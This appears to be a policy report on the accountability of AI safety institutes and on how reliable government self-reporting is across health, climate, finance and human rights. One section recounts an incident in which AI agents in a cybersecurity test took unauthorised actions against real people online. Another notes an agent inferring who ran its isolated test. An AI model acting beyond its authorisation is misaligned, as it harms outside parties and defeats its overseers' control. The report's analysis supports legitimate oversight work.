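| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and examines developers' safety claims. People with employee-like access can examine a model's answers and also how the company monitors its models and makes decisions. This can matter more than early access to the model, because many of the risks arise inside the company before release.

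Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's independence and power. A bank can't remove its examiners, because the law puts them there and the regulator can punish the bank. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and its staff can't order the company to change anything.

The right to redact also leaves room for disagreement about what "narrow" means. A customer's name is easy to remove without changing a report's conclusion, but removing the only example of a failed safeguard would change what readers could learn, even if the example were only one paragraph long. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking each redaction, giving its reason, and stating whether the public text still supports their conclusion.

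METR came close to doing the last of these in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed with Anthropic that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the missing examples count against Anthropic's monitoring, but they can't check them.

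That review is evidence that a private evaluator can criticise a company it relies on, though others might not, and those with weaker rights to publish would find it harder. A government institute could ask for the same written terms as METR and also ask the company to promise that a critical report won't end the institute's access, but only a law could make that promise reliable.

### The August 2026 incident report as a test of candour

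On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Some AI agents trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour. A week later it published its *Incident Report* (2026), along with a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as 35 pages long.

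The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and the investigation found no resulting harm outside the tests.

These figures let a reader work out more than the summary reports. Such actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs, which makes its rate about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35, which makes its rate about 3%. The other five models shared 44 runs and took no such actions. The runs weren't fully independent of one another, so the 21% describes this test and is not a forecast. An institute trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to have published the numbers needed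 to calculate it.

The institute also acknowledged its own part. It had deliberately switched off some of the developers' safeguards and given the agents open internet access. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Some of the agents' instructions were wrong and made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were prohibited, and the monitoring that detected such uses wasn't designed to watch the test in real time.

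Other passages are more favourable to the institute. It calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. It also calls the test "controlled", although the agents had reached people outside it for up to three days before anyone noticed. The admissions make it unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' new models, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to Pinsent Masons. GitHub, the software-sharing platform, also confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules, so the institute isn't the only source for the account.

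The institute ran the investigation itself and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had misbehaved. The companies could explain things about their models that the institute couldn't see, but they had a stake in the explanation. The institute said it also intended to have METR do an independent review and was still agreeing on its scope.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped the AI Security Institute with the repairs that let it resume most of its tests by 1 October. The centre has expertise the institute needed, but it is also part of the British government. On 23 October the institute published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Its list of publications up to 26 October doesn't include a review by METR.

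*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a test of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what a body did, a competent forum can make the body justify it, and that forum can impose consequences. The incident report largely met the first condition. The other two could be met in principle, because Parliament could question the institute's staff and ministers could replace its leaders. But no outside body had a duty to examine the incident or to decide whether the tests could restart.

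The incident is a limited test of candour because it would have been difficult to hide. The institute had to warn GitHub and contact other people the agents had affected, and any of them could have spoken to a journalist. A better test is whether an institute reports failures that only its own staff know about. In April 2026 the UK institute published a modest example, in which an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. The audit of past tests that the institute promised in August could provide stronger evidence if the institute publishes the findings.

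### Measuring an AI institute against the Paris Principles

The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in resolution 48/134 in 1993, are an existing standard for judging whether a body that a government funds is independent of it. They apply to national human rights institutions, such as commissions and ombudsmen, which investigate abuses and advise the government. The principles require a broad mandate set out in a constitution or a law, a membership that represents different parts of society, fixed terms for members, and enough money for an institution to have its own staff and premises. The institution must be free to consider any question within its remit, obtain the documents it needs and address the public directly.

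The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, their international association, decides which institutions meet the standard. A committee of four people from institutions that have already passed, one from each of four world regions, reviews an institution's laws, finances and behavior in practice. Full compliance earns A status and partial compliance earns B. Institutions with A status can speak at the UN Human Rights Council and vote within the alliance.

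The committee normally reviews each A-status institution every five years and can start a special review earlier. If the committee proposes a downgrade, the institution usually gets a year to provide evidence that it still complies. Thailand's commission lost its A status in 2015, partly because of how the country selected its commissioners. It regained the status in 2022, after a new law changed the selection process. The downgrade gave supporters of that reform an argument that their government found hard to dismiss.

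Nobody has accredited an AI institute in this way. The table informally applies the main criteria to the UK institute, and neither the alliance nor the institute was involved.

| Criterion | Evidence on the UK institute | Informal verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate set out in law | It has no statute | Not met |
| Autonomy from government | It is part of a ministry | Not met |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | No law sets them | Not met |
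| Membership from different parts of society | No rule requires it | Not met |
| Adequate resources | It has more than 100 technical staff and large public funding | Met |
| Control over its own budget | Ministers decide | Not met |
| Power to obtain information | Developers cooperate voluntarily | Not met |
| Freedom to choose its questions | It sets research topics within a remit that ministers can change | Partly met |
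| Freedom to address the public | It publishes often but has no legal right to | Partly met |

An institution with these results would have little chance of A status. Most of the criteria it fails concern its legal position, while those it meets fully or in part concern its conduct. The institute can act independently today, but it has few means of resisting a minister who wants to end that independence.

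The Paris Principles don't fit AI institutes perfectly. A human rights commission spends much of its time judging the government, so it needs a lot of distance from ministers. An AI institute mostly tests companies' products, and a minister may not care whether a particular foreign chatbot passes. The Principles also cover dependence on private companies in much less detail than dependence on government. An adapted version would need rules on joint research, free computing credits, staff who move between institutes and developers, and what happens when a company refuses access.

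Accreditation could still help a panel. The panel could publish a grade for each institute and explain which subjects the grade affected, instead of accepting or rejecting national reports as a whole. The UK institute might earn a good grade for its tests of models and a poor one for any assessment of British AI policy. Finding enough qualified peers would be difficult at the start, because first reviewers from institutes that were themselves part of ministries might not see much wrong with that arrangement.

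### The case for staying close to government

The main argument against making an institute more independent is that it could lose access to the national security information that makes it useful. In 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state evaluators can use such information, which others don't have. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to share what they know about weapons programmes with a body that the government doesn't control.

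Closeness to government may also help with access. Companies let the UK institute switch off safeguards that ordinary customers can't touch, because they regard it as a trusted partner. But METR's position at Anthropic shows that a private organisation can also get very deep access. An institute that belongs to one government can lose access when another government objects, as the White House's request showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an honest broker because it sits outside both AI superpowers. It would be more convincing in that role if it were less closely tied to a prime minister's diplomacy.

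The most obvious benefit of an institute's closeness to government is influence. The day after the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, he quoted their letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A university professor who sent the same four-page letter might have waited months for a reply. The institute's access to the prime minister probably made its warning more effective, although he had already begun to make AI safety a priority.

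Most of these benefits don't require ministers to have full control. Staff can have security clearances and work with intelligence agencies while a law gives their director a fixed term. The prime minister can read a warning first without being able to keep it private forever. Parliament could let the government withhold details that would help an attacker, and have a small security-cleared committee check that officials didn't use this power to hide embarrassing information. The institute would still depend on the government for secrets, but a minister who disliked its findings would have a harder time suppressing them.

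## How reliable is self-reporting by governments in other fields?

Governments tend to rate themselves higher than outsiders do, though their reports usually have some value. Between 2016 and 2023, countries rated their own readiness for epidemics an average of 13 points out of 100 higher than the scores that visiting experts helped to set. Some countries' reports of methane emissions look several times too low when researchers compare them with satellite data, and a few look too high. In finance, the threat of being put on a public list has pushed governments to reform their rules on money laundering, but researchers haven't shown that laundering has declined. Governments that report repeatedly on torture seem to behave somewhat better, although the committee that reads their reports can't punish anyone.

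All four regimes have run long enough for researchers to compare governments' reports with other evidence, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Health: two scores for the same country

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among 196 countries on preventing and containing diseases that could cross borders. Each country must report every year on how well it could do this. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes the form that countries fill in, known as SPAR. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced it in 2018 to replace an older questionnaire. The 2021 edition has 35 indicators in 15 areas, and officials rate each indicator from 1 to 5. Multiplying the rating by 20 gives a score out of 100.

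Sierra Leone's officials score their government's performance on health security in a workshop of two or three days, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. People from the health, animal health, environment and security services discuss the evidence for each score in small groups, then propose scores to the whole workshop, which has to agree on them. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention help. One official would find it hard to invent a score in front of so many colleagues, but most of those colleagues also work for the government they are scoring.

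WHO added an outside check in February 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a government scores itself on a separate form, and a team of foreign specialists then visits, questions officials and tries to agree with them on a score for each indicator. WHO publishes the report. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) notes that every country must complete the annual self-assessment, SPAR, but a JEE happens only when a government asks for one, ideally every four or five years.

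Bishowkarma and colleagues compared the two scores wherever a country had both from the same calendar year. They found 108 such pairs from 93 countries and made 1,445 comparisons between indicators that covered the same subject. The self-scores were higher by 13.2 points on average (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level. The gap was largest for countries in the middle of the scale, partly because scores near the bottom or top have less room to differ.

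The gap can arise without dishonesty, because officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity while visitors ask whether it works. For example, a ministry could give a hospital credit for its written infection-control plan, while visitors could give it a lower score after finding that none of its nurses had read the plan.

The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. In the last period, the average difference was statistically significant for only 3 of the 28 matched indicators. Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute this to forms with clearer definitions and scoring that builds up step by step. This is plausible, because the oldest questionnaire didn't use the five levels, which made it harder to compare with a JEE.

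But the improvement doesn't show that governments became more candid. With 108 pairs from 93 countries, most countries appear only once, so the later figures mainly describe different governments from the earlier ones. The last period also has only 22 pairs, compared with 52 in the first, which makes a real difference harder to detect. If a country has its JEE in May and fills in SPAR in December, as Sierra Leone does, its officials already know the visitors' score and may copy it. All the researchers work for WHO, which designed both forms, so they have an interest in finding that the forms agree.

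*An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core* found that countries with high self-scores also tended to get high scores from visiting evaluators. The correlations between matched indicators ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall exactly together. The self-scores were fairly good at distinguishing strong countries from weak ones, even when they were too high for both.

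*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020 with their JEE scores and with their scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking that outside experts compile. The correlation with deaths was 0.37 for the JEE and 0.31 for the index. Both correlations are weak and positive, so countries with better scores had, if anything, slightly more recorded deaths, the opposite of what WHO would have hoped for. A simple prediction from JEE scores would account for about 14% of the variation in deaths (0.37 squared).

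By July 2020 the virus had hit many rich, well-connected countries with older populations, and these countries also had high scores. A well-prepared country may also count its deaths more completely. Good preparation therefore probably didn't cause deaths, but the scores would still have been a poor guide in 2019 to which countries would suffer least. The self-scores did no better, since Bishowkarma and colleagues report that earlier studies found no clear link between COVID-19 outcomes and either SPAR or the JEE.

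The scores seem more informative about ordinary diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* looked at 96 countries and found that JEE scores were little use for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but that countries with higher scores had lower death rates from other infectious diseases. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of outbreaks between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10% higher capacity score was associated with 14–20% fewer disease threats that crossed borders. Those scores came mostly from self-assessment, because the JEE barely existed at the time.

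Wealth could explain much of this, since a rich country can afford both a good laboratory and a good hospital. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared JEE scores with deaths after adjusting for national wealth, health spending, access to care and the age of the population. Simple correlations like those from 2020 can't separate these influences.

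The two forms can therefore agree closely and still fail to measure what matters in an emergency. The Global Health Security Index, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 with the JEE, partly because it uses some JEE results, yet neither predicted how countries would fare in the pandemic.

### Climate: comparing reports with the air

Governments base the emissions inventories they send to the UN climate convention mostly on standard figures, which can be wrong for a particular country. Suppose a country has 10 million cattle and the standard figure is 50 kilograms of methane per animal a year, so it reports 500,000 tonnes. If its cattle actually emit 75 kilograms each, the true total is 750,000 tonnes, and the report misses a third of it even though the officials were honest and followed every rule.

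Rich countries and some former communist ones have long submitted detailed greenhouse gas inventories every year, with figures going back to 1990. Developing countries could report less often, in less detail and sometimes with older methods. Since 2024, the Paris Agreement has required most of them to report every two years in common tables. Those that lack capacity can still use easier rules for some items, and the poorest countries and small islands may report when they choose. Experts from other countries review each report, question the government and list what it should improve. Other governments can then ask questions in an open session. The agreement requires the process to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty.

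Scientists can check the totals without any government's permission, because methane mixes into air that satellites and ground stations can observe. In a method called inversion, they start with an assumed map of emissions, use a weather model to work out how much methane should be in the air above each place, and adjust the map until the results fit the observations. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais et al., 2025) compares reports that governments had filed by February 2023 with inversions from several research groups. The table gives some of its results for methane from all human activities.

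| Country or region | Reporting rules before 2024 | Inversions compared with the government's figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Full | 9–11% lower |
| Russia | Full | About 6% higher |
| European Union | Full | 8% higher in the 2000s, 15% higher in the 2010s |
| Mexico | Easier | About the same |
| China, 2010–2015 | Easier | 11% lower from satellites, 7% higher from ground stations |
| India | Easier | More than 50% higher |
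| Pakistan | Easier | More than 50% higher |

The biggest gaps in the table are in countries with easier reporting rules, but Mexico and China also use those rules and report totals close to what scientists infer from air measurements.

The approved method seems to explain a good part of India's gap. India and Bangladesh both used standard figures from the UN climate panel's 2006 guidelines. A recalculation with the 2019 guidelines, cited by Deng and colleagues, raised estimated livestock emissions by 48–60% in India and 42–61% in Bangladesh, so both countries could have reported too little without hiding anything.

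Infrequent reporting caused a different problem in the Persian Gulf. For the 2010s, inversions put methane emissions from fossil fuels there at eight or nine times what governments had reported. Iraq had reported only once, for 1997, and Oman only once, for 1994, so the researchers had to fill in the missing years before they could add up a regional total. The reports also left out very large leaks that last less than a day, as most countries' reports do. Much of the discrepancy could therefore come from old reports and a category that nobody had to count, rather than from fraud.

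A Harvard team led by James East made a newer and more detailed comparison, covering 161 countries in 2023. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025) estimates that human activities released 375 million tonnes of methane, 15% more than the 326 million in official reports. The estimate was more than 50% above the government's figure in 44 countries and at least 23% below it in another quarter of the countries. China, for example, had reported 21.2 million tonnes from coal mines, but the team estimated 14.0 million.

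A government trying to look good would not exaggerate its emissions, so many of these errors must have more ordinary causes. China, for instance, has been moving to surface mines that leak less gas, and its reported figure may not yet reflect the change. The team's estimate of the global total is also uncertain, with a range of 299 to 392 million tonnes that includes the official figure. The evidence of under-reporting is clearer for particular industries and countries. The Salata Institute's *New tool lets anyone audit a country’s methane claims* (2026) puts emissions from oil and gas at 4.8 times the reported level in Venezuela and about 1.55 times in the United States, which has some of the most detailed reporting in the world.

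Inversions are less independent of governments than they first appear. East's team used the governments' own reports as its starting map. Where satellites see little, the model has few observations with which to correct that map, and the estimate stays close to what the government said. If we ignore measurement noise, the relationship in a simple case is:

estimate = s × true emissions + (1 − s) × reported emissions

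The sensitivity s measures how much the satellite data influence the estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), with the government's reported figure supplying the rest. Suppose a country emits 4 million tonnes and reports 2 million. If s is 0.9, the estimate is 3.8 million, and the report is obviously false. If s is 0.1, the estimate is 2.2 million, and the report looks almost right. In Indonesia, the world's second largest coal producer, satellites collected too few observations for researchers to correct the low figure the government had reported for its mines.

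The two comparisons also reach opposite results for Venezuela. Deng and colleagues found that the country's reported fossil fuel emissions for 2010 were about four times as high as the satellite-based estimate. East's team estimated that its oil and gas emissions in 2023 were 4.8 times as high as the government reported. Both could be right, because the years, satellites and models differ, and Venezuela's oil output collapsed in between. But a reviewer who had read only one comparison would have accused the government of overreporting or underreporting, depending on which one it was.

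No country has to compare its report with atmospheric data, though Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia do so voluntarily. Since 2022 a UN system has also sent alerts about very large leaks directly to contacts named by governments. *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), an annual report by the International Energy Agency, describes some repairs prompted by these alerts but many slow responses. The agency estimates that oil and gas emissions would have been about 6 million tonnes lower if every country had acted on the 2025 alerts within the time the agency recommends. The alerts give officials a leak's location, which is much more useful to them than learning that their national total is 30% too low.

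The atmospheric check also works when a government stops cooperating. The Salata Institute noted in January 2026 that the United States had just withdrawn from the UN climate convention, and that scientists could still estimate American emissions from satellites and other public data.

### Finance: a public list that banks read

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It evaluates countries in a process that takes well over a year. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, set out the steps:

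1. At least six months before the visit, the FATF's secretariat agrees on a timetable with the government. The government gathers evidence that its laws meet the standards and that its system works.
2. The secretariat picks a team of about five experts from other countries, including specialists in law, finance and policing.
3. The team visits for about ten working days and questions officials about anything that the documents leave unclear.
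4. The team drafts a report, outside reviewers comment on it, and the team and the government try to settle their disagreements. This takes at least 27 weeks.
5. The FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and have the final say over its wording.

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which it publishes three times a year. Countries on this list have agreed to a plan to fix them. Those that don't cooperate can go on a "black list". The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks abroad use it to decide which customers need extra checks. A bank in New York may delay payments to a listed country, ask for more documents or stop dealing with its banks.

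Researchers have struggled to measure the cost of grey-listing, because a listed country usually has other problems that also deter investors. To separate out the effect of listing, Lagarda and Verastegui compared countries' financial flows around the time of listing with the flows they would expect given economic conditions, which they selected with an algorithm from a large set. They also looked for a sudden drop in flows on the day the listing was published, since a country's other problems rarely worsen on that same day. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which spent time on the grey list.

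They found that listing reduced money coming into a country by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130–260 million for an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter. The drop at the publication date alone was 1.2–1.4% of GDP. Money leaving the country changed less. When a country got off the list, it recovered only 40–70% of what it had lost, probably because banks are slower to rebuild a relationship than to end one.

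Other estimates vary widely. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) also found a large fall in inflows, averaging 7.6% of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. The law firm also summarises an analysis of interbank payment messages from 2004 to 2014, in which listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments. Some earlier studies found no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to the studies' use of annual data, which can hide sudden changes, but part of their own evidence comes from proprietary bank records that other researchers can't easily check. It is now fairly well established that grey-listing reduces inflows, but not by how much.

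Governments have responded to this pressure. The U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a briefing on sub-Saharan Africa, concludes that listing has driven successful reforms, because countries commit to an action plan and have a strong reason to complete it. A finance minister who can tell parliament that the country is losing foreign money every month is more likely to get a banking law passed.

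Lagarda and Verastegui say their results don't show that the reforms reduced money laundering. Some of the missing payments may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, where the authorities see less. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite 2025 research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. For example, a law that makes banks report suspicious payments achieves as little as Sarovia's incident form if nobody reads the reports.

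The FATF's own results support the complaint about box-ticking. A 2022 FATF review of 120 countries found that about half had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but fewer than a tenth applied such rules effectively. This gap measures the problem better than any count of new laws, though it is based on evaluators' ratings rather than crime data. The current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether countries' systems work in practice.

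The burden also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found the drop in inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Listing therefore puts more pressure on a country that relies on foreign banks than on one that doesn't, even if their weaknesses are equally serious.

### Human rights: reporting on torture

The Convention against Torture requires governments to report within a year of joining and every four years after that. The Committee against Torture, made up of ten independent experts, reads each report alongside accounts from human rights groups, which often contradict it. The committee questions the government's representatives in public and publishes its conclusions, with recommendations for the government to act on before its next report. It can't impose fines or report a country to banks.

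The accuracy of governments' reports on torture is hard to study because torture happens in secret, so researchers have mostly asked whether reporting changes what governments do. The best-known work on this is by the American political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) used data on the reports that governments had sent to the UN Committee Against Torture, and found that torture became less widespread as governments went through the process repeatedly. A single report seemed to matter less than a series of them.

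They tried to explain the improvement in a second article. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, examined several human rights treaties and documented four ways in which reporting can help:

- Officials who deal regularly with foreign experts and counterparts may come to accept the treaty's standards as their own. The article calls this elite socialization.
- Preparing a report can teach a government about its own country. A justice ministry that has to state how many prisoners complained of beatings may discover that no one keeps a record, and start one.
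- Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians can use the process at home. They can write a rival report, publicise the committee's questions and ask the minister about them in parliament.
- Judges and lawmakers can use the committee's conclusions when they interpret or write laws.

Most of these don't depend on the report being honest. If a government falsely denies in its report that its police beat suspects, a local group can still send medical records to the committee, and the minister then has to answer questions about them in public. This works much less well where the government imprisons campaigners and controls the newspapers.

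Critics doubt that the treaties do much. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that governments often broke the treaties they had ratified, and that ratification was sometimes associated with worse conduct than she would have expected without it. She suggested that joining a treaty can relieve the pressure on a government to improve. Her results concern ratification, though, and a government can ratify a treaty without ever reporting. Creamer and Simmons studied what governments did after joining, so both findings could be correct.

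A harder objection is that governments choose whether to report, and many report years late. A new democracy that has just dismissed its secret police has good reasons to report on time, and torture would probably decline there even without a review by the committee in Geneva. In earlier work, Creamer and Simmons found that newly democratic governments tended to write better reports. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but no one has assigned countries to report at random, so the controls may have missed other differences between them. Evidence that a newspaper covered a hearing or a parliament debated it also doesn't show how many people escaped torture as a result.

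Torture is also hard to measure. Researchers usually rely on ratings based on reports by governments and human rights groups. As with Sarovia's incident reports, these ratings could get worse simply because more victims came forward. That would hide some of the benefit of reporting, so this weakness doesn't support the critics' case.

### What the differences between the regimes can explain

| | Method | Outside check | Who sees the result? | What can follow? |
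|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Levels from 1 to 5 on a common form | Visit by foreign experts, if the government asks | The public | No penalty; scores can influence spending |
| Climate | Common formulas and standard figures | Expert review under the treaty; satellites, outside it | The public | Recommendations |
| Finance | Evidence that the country meets a common standard | Compulsory visit, then a decision by the FATF's members | The public | Listing, followed by loss of foreign money |
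| Human rights | Mostly a written account | Ten experts, with evidence from campaigners | The public | Recommendations and pressure at home |

Differences in method explain some of the errors quite well. The gap between health scores narrowed as the forms became more precise, although the countries in the sample changed too. In climate reporting, researchers can trace the underestimate of India's livestock emissions to specific standard figures. A common method prevents governments from choosing a flattering formula, but if the formula is wrong, many countries make the same error. None of these regimes has comparison rounds like those of the measurement institutes, where every institute measures the same object and can see whose result is wrong.

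Some errors are easier to find than others because outside checks differ between fields. Anyone with the right data can look for a country's methane emissions, but a foreign health team needs an invitation, and a torture victim may be too frightened to speak. The list of known errors in climate reports is therefore long partly because those reports are checked better. Human rights reports could easily be less accurate, but researchers have far fewer ways to check them.

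The consequences of a bad result help explain how quickly governments change their laws. Countries on the FATF's grey list lose money, and they have completed reforms they had neglected. A government with a poor health score loses very little and may even find it easier to attract aid, so it has less reason to hurry or to cheat. But a severe penalty gives officials a strong reason to satisfy the evaluators, which they can often do without solving the underlying problem. The gap between laws and practice in the FATF's review fits this explanation.

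The effect of publicity is harder to measure, because all four regimes publish most of their results. The human rights research gives the best reason to think publicity matters, since campaigners can't use a report they haven't seen. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare countries that report publicly with similar countries that report in secret under similar rules.

The comparison also can't show which regime produces the most honest governments, because researchers measured different things in each field: the gap between two scores in health, the gap between reported emissions and atmospheric measurements in climate, flows of money in finance, and the treatment of prisoners in human rights. A health score that is 13 points too high can't be ranked against a methane report that is 15% too low. The FATF studies don't measure whether reports are truthful, since a country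 could lose foreign money after accurately describing its weak laws to the evaluators.

Differences in national wealth may confound all of these results. Poorer countries have fewer statisticians, use simpler methods, depend more on foreign banks and often have weaker courts and newspapers. When their reports are less accurate or their reforms more superficial, the cause could be the design of the regime or a shortage of people to carry it out. The climate evidence helps a little to separate these two causes, because Mexico reported accurately under the easier rules, while the United States apparently under-reported its oil and gas emissions under the full ones.

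Nobody knows how much false reporting outside checks prevent. A health ministry that expects a visit next year may lower its own scores in advance to avoid embarrassment, and that effect wouldn't appear in the gap between its scores and the visitors' scores. Researchers could look for it by comparing the self-scores of countries that had a JEE scheduled with those of similar countries that didn't. They would have to use scores from before the visit, because officials could copy the visitors' answers afterward.

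## Who would check the reports, and why would governments be honest?

No international body is responsible for checking national reports on AI. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise checks, and in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new institution that could help with this work. Checks discourage false reports only if they catch enough of them and governments face consequences when caught. The reporting duties that governments have accepted so far carry almost no such consequences.

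### Proposals for an international check

The most detailed proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would treat AI oversight much like aviation safety. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify a country's whole system for overseeing civilian AI rather than individual companies or models. Two of the 12 contributors worked at Microsoft and most of the others at universities and research institutes.

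The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would write these into law, for example by licensing the developers of very large models and the operators of large data centres. The organisation would then judge each country's law and its regulator's ability to enforce it. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

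The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, already works in a similar way. It audits how each state oversees aviation and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to governments. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest going further and making trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would then have to change its own law. They accept that this version would be harder to launch, and that it could collapse if a country with a large market left.

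Other proposals would shift the UN's role from judging towards coordinating. Participants at the 2024 workshop that the Royal Society summarised doubted that the UN climate panel's model would suit AI, because the evidence changes so quickly. They thought the UN might do better to bring the safety institutes together and spread good practice. They also thought it could have a role in requiring reports on AI's effects on human rights and the environment. The summary doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Society or the participants.

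Pouget and colleagues wanted two international reports. Governments would help write a broad one at the UN. Independent scientists would write a faster, annual one on the risks of advanced AI, possibly hosted by the network of institutes. National reports would fit better with the UN report, since governments would already be helping to write it.

Three Oxford researchers, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), sent the UN a plan for its AI panel before the General Assembly had settled the design. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for experts to draft the annual report, drawing partly on the safety institutes' work, and for a council of 40 governments to approve it. Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and a two-thirds majority, or 27 governments, could change the text. The researchers expected this to make governments take the report more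 seriously. But if the report had also drawn on national self-evaluations, governments would have been editing findings about themselves and their rivals. The General Assembly gave governments no such power over the Panel's findings.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a New York University roadmap funded by Norway, proposes a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and minimum disclosure rules. A separate mechanism would set a baseline for documents and offer templates for countries to recognise one another's rules. The roadmap describes the UN Panel as collecting and validating safety data, but the Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research and does not clearly cover that work. Governments would probably have to extend the mandate first.

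| Proposal | Who would assess the evidence? | What would governments supply? | Does it require national self-assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Information on their laws and enforcement | No |
| Royal Society workshop | Possibly the UN | Good practice, perhaps reports on AI's effects | Not explicitly |
| Pouget and colleagues | Scientists, with governments involved in one of two reports | Data for the UN report | No |
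| Morse and colleagues | Experts, then a council of governments | Institutes' existing work | No |
| Camelli and de Mooij | The UN Panel and national regulators | Test results and documents about their rules | No |
| Fournier-Tombs | An international panel | Their own evaluations, under common guidance | Yes |

Most of these designs therefore need national data but could work without governments evaluating themselves. Fournier-Tombs's suggestion depends on self-evaluation and leaves open who would check the results.

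In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability, but it doesn't specify whether the institution would verify companies, governments or both. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the institution resembles a global body Anthropic had proposed. The first signatories represent five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. By 25 September the number of signatory countries had grown to 26, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

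### When does exaggeration pay?

Suppose a government gains a benefit b, such as foreign investment or votes, by overstating how well it oversees AI. Outside checks catch the overstatement with probability p, and the government then loses c, perhaps because investors stop trusting its figures. On average it gains b − p × c, so overstating pays when:

b > p × c

If b is 10 and c is 50, the two sides are equal when p is 0.2, so checks must catch more than one overstatement in five to make honesty the better choice.

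Deterring governments from overstating in their reports is harder than it sounds, because reviewers may not examine a report, or may examine it and miss the overstatement. If they examine half of all reports and notice 30% of the overstatements in those, they catch only 15% overall. A government that gains 10 by overstating and faces a penalty of 50 if caught therefore has an expected loss of only 7.5. With those payoffs, deterring it would require more frequent or better reviews.

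More checking doesn't help if the penalty is too small. With b at 10 and c at 8, a government would still gain from exaggerating even if reviewers caught it every time. AI is roughly in this situation, since an exaggerated report might bring a few days of bad publicity. The plan by Trager and colleagues would raise c by threatening access to foreign markets. That threat would matter a lot to a country that sells AI products and much less to one like Sarovia, which only buys them.

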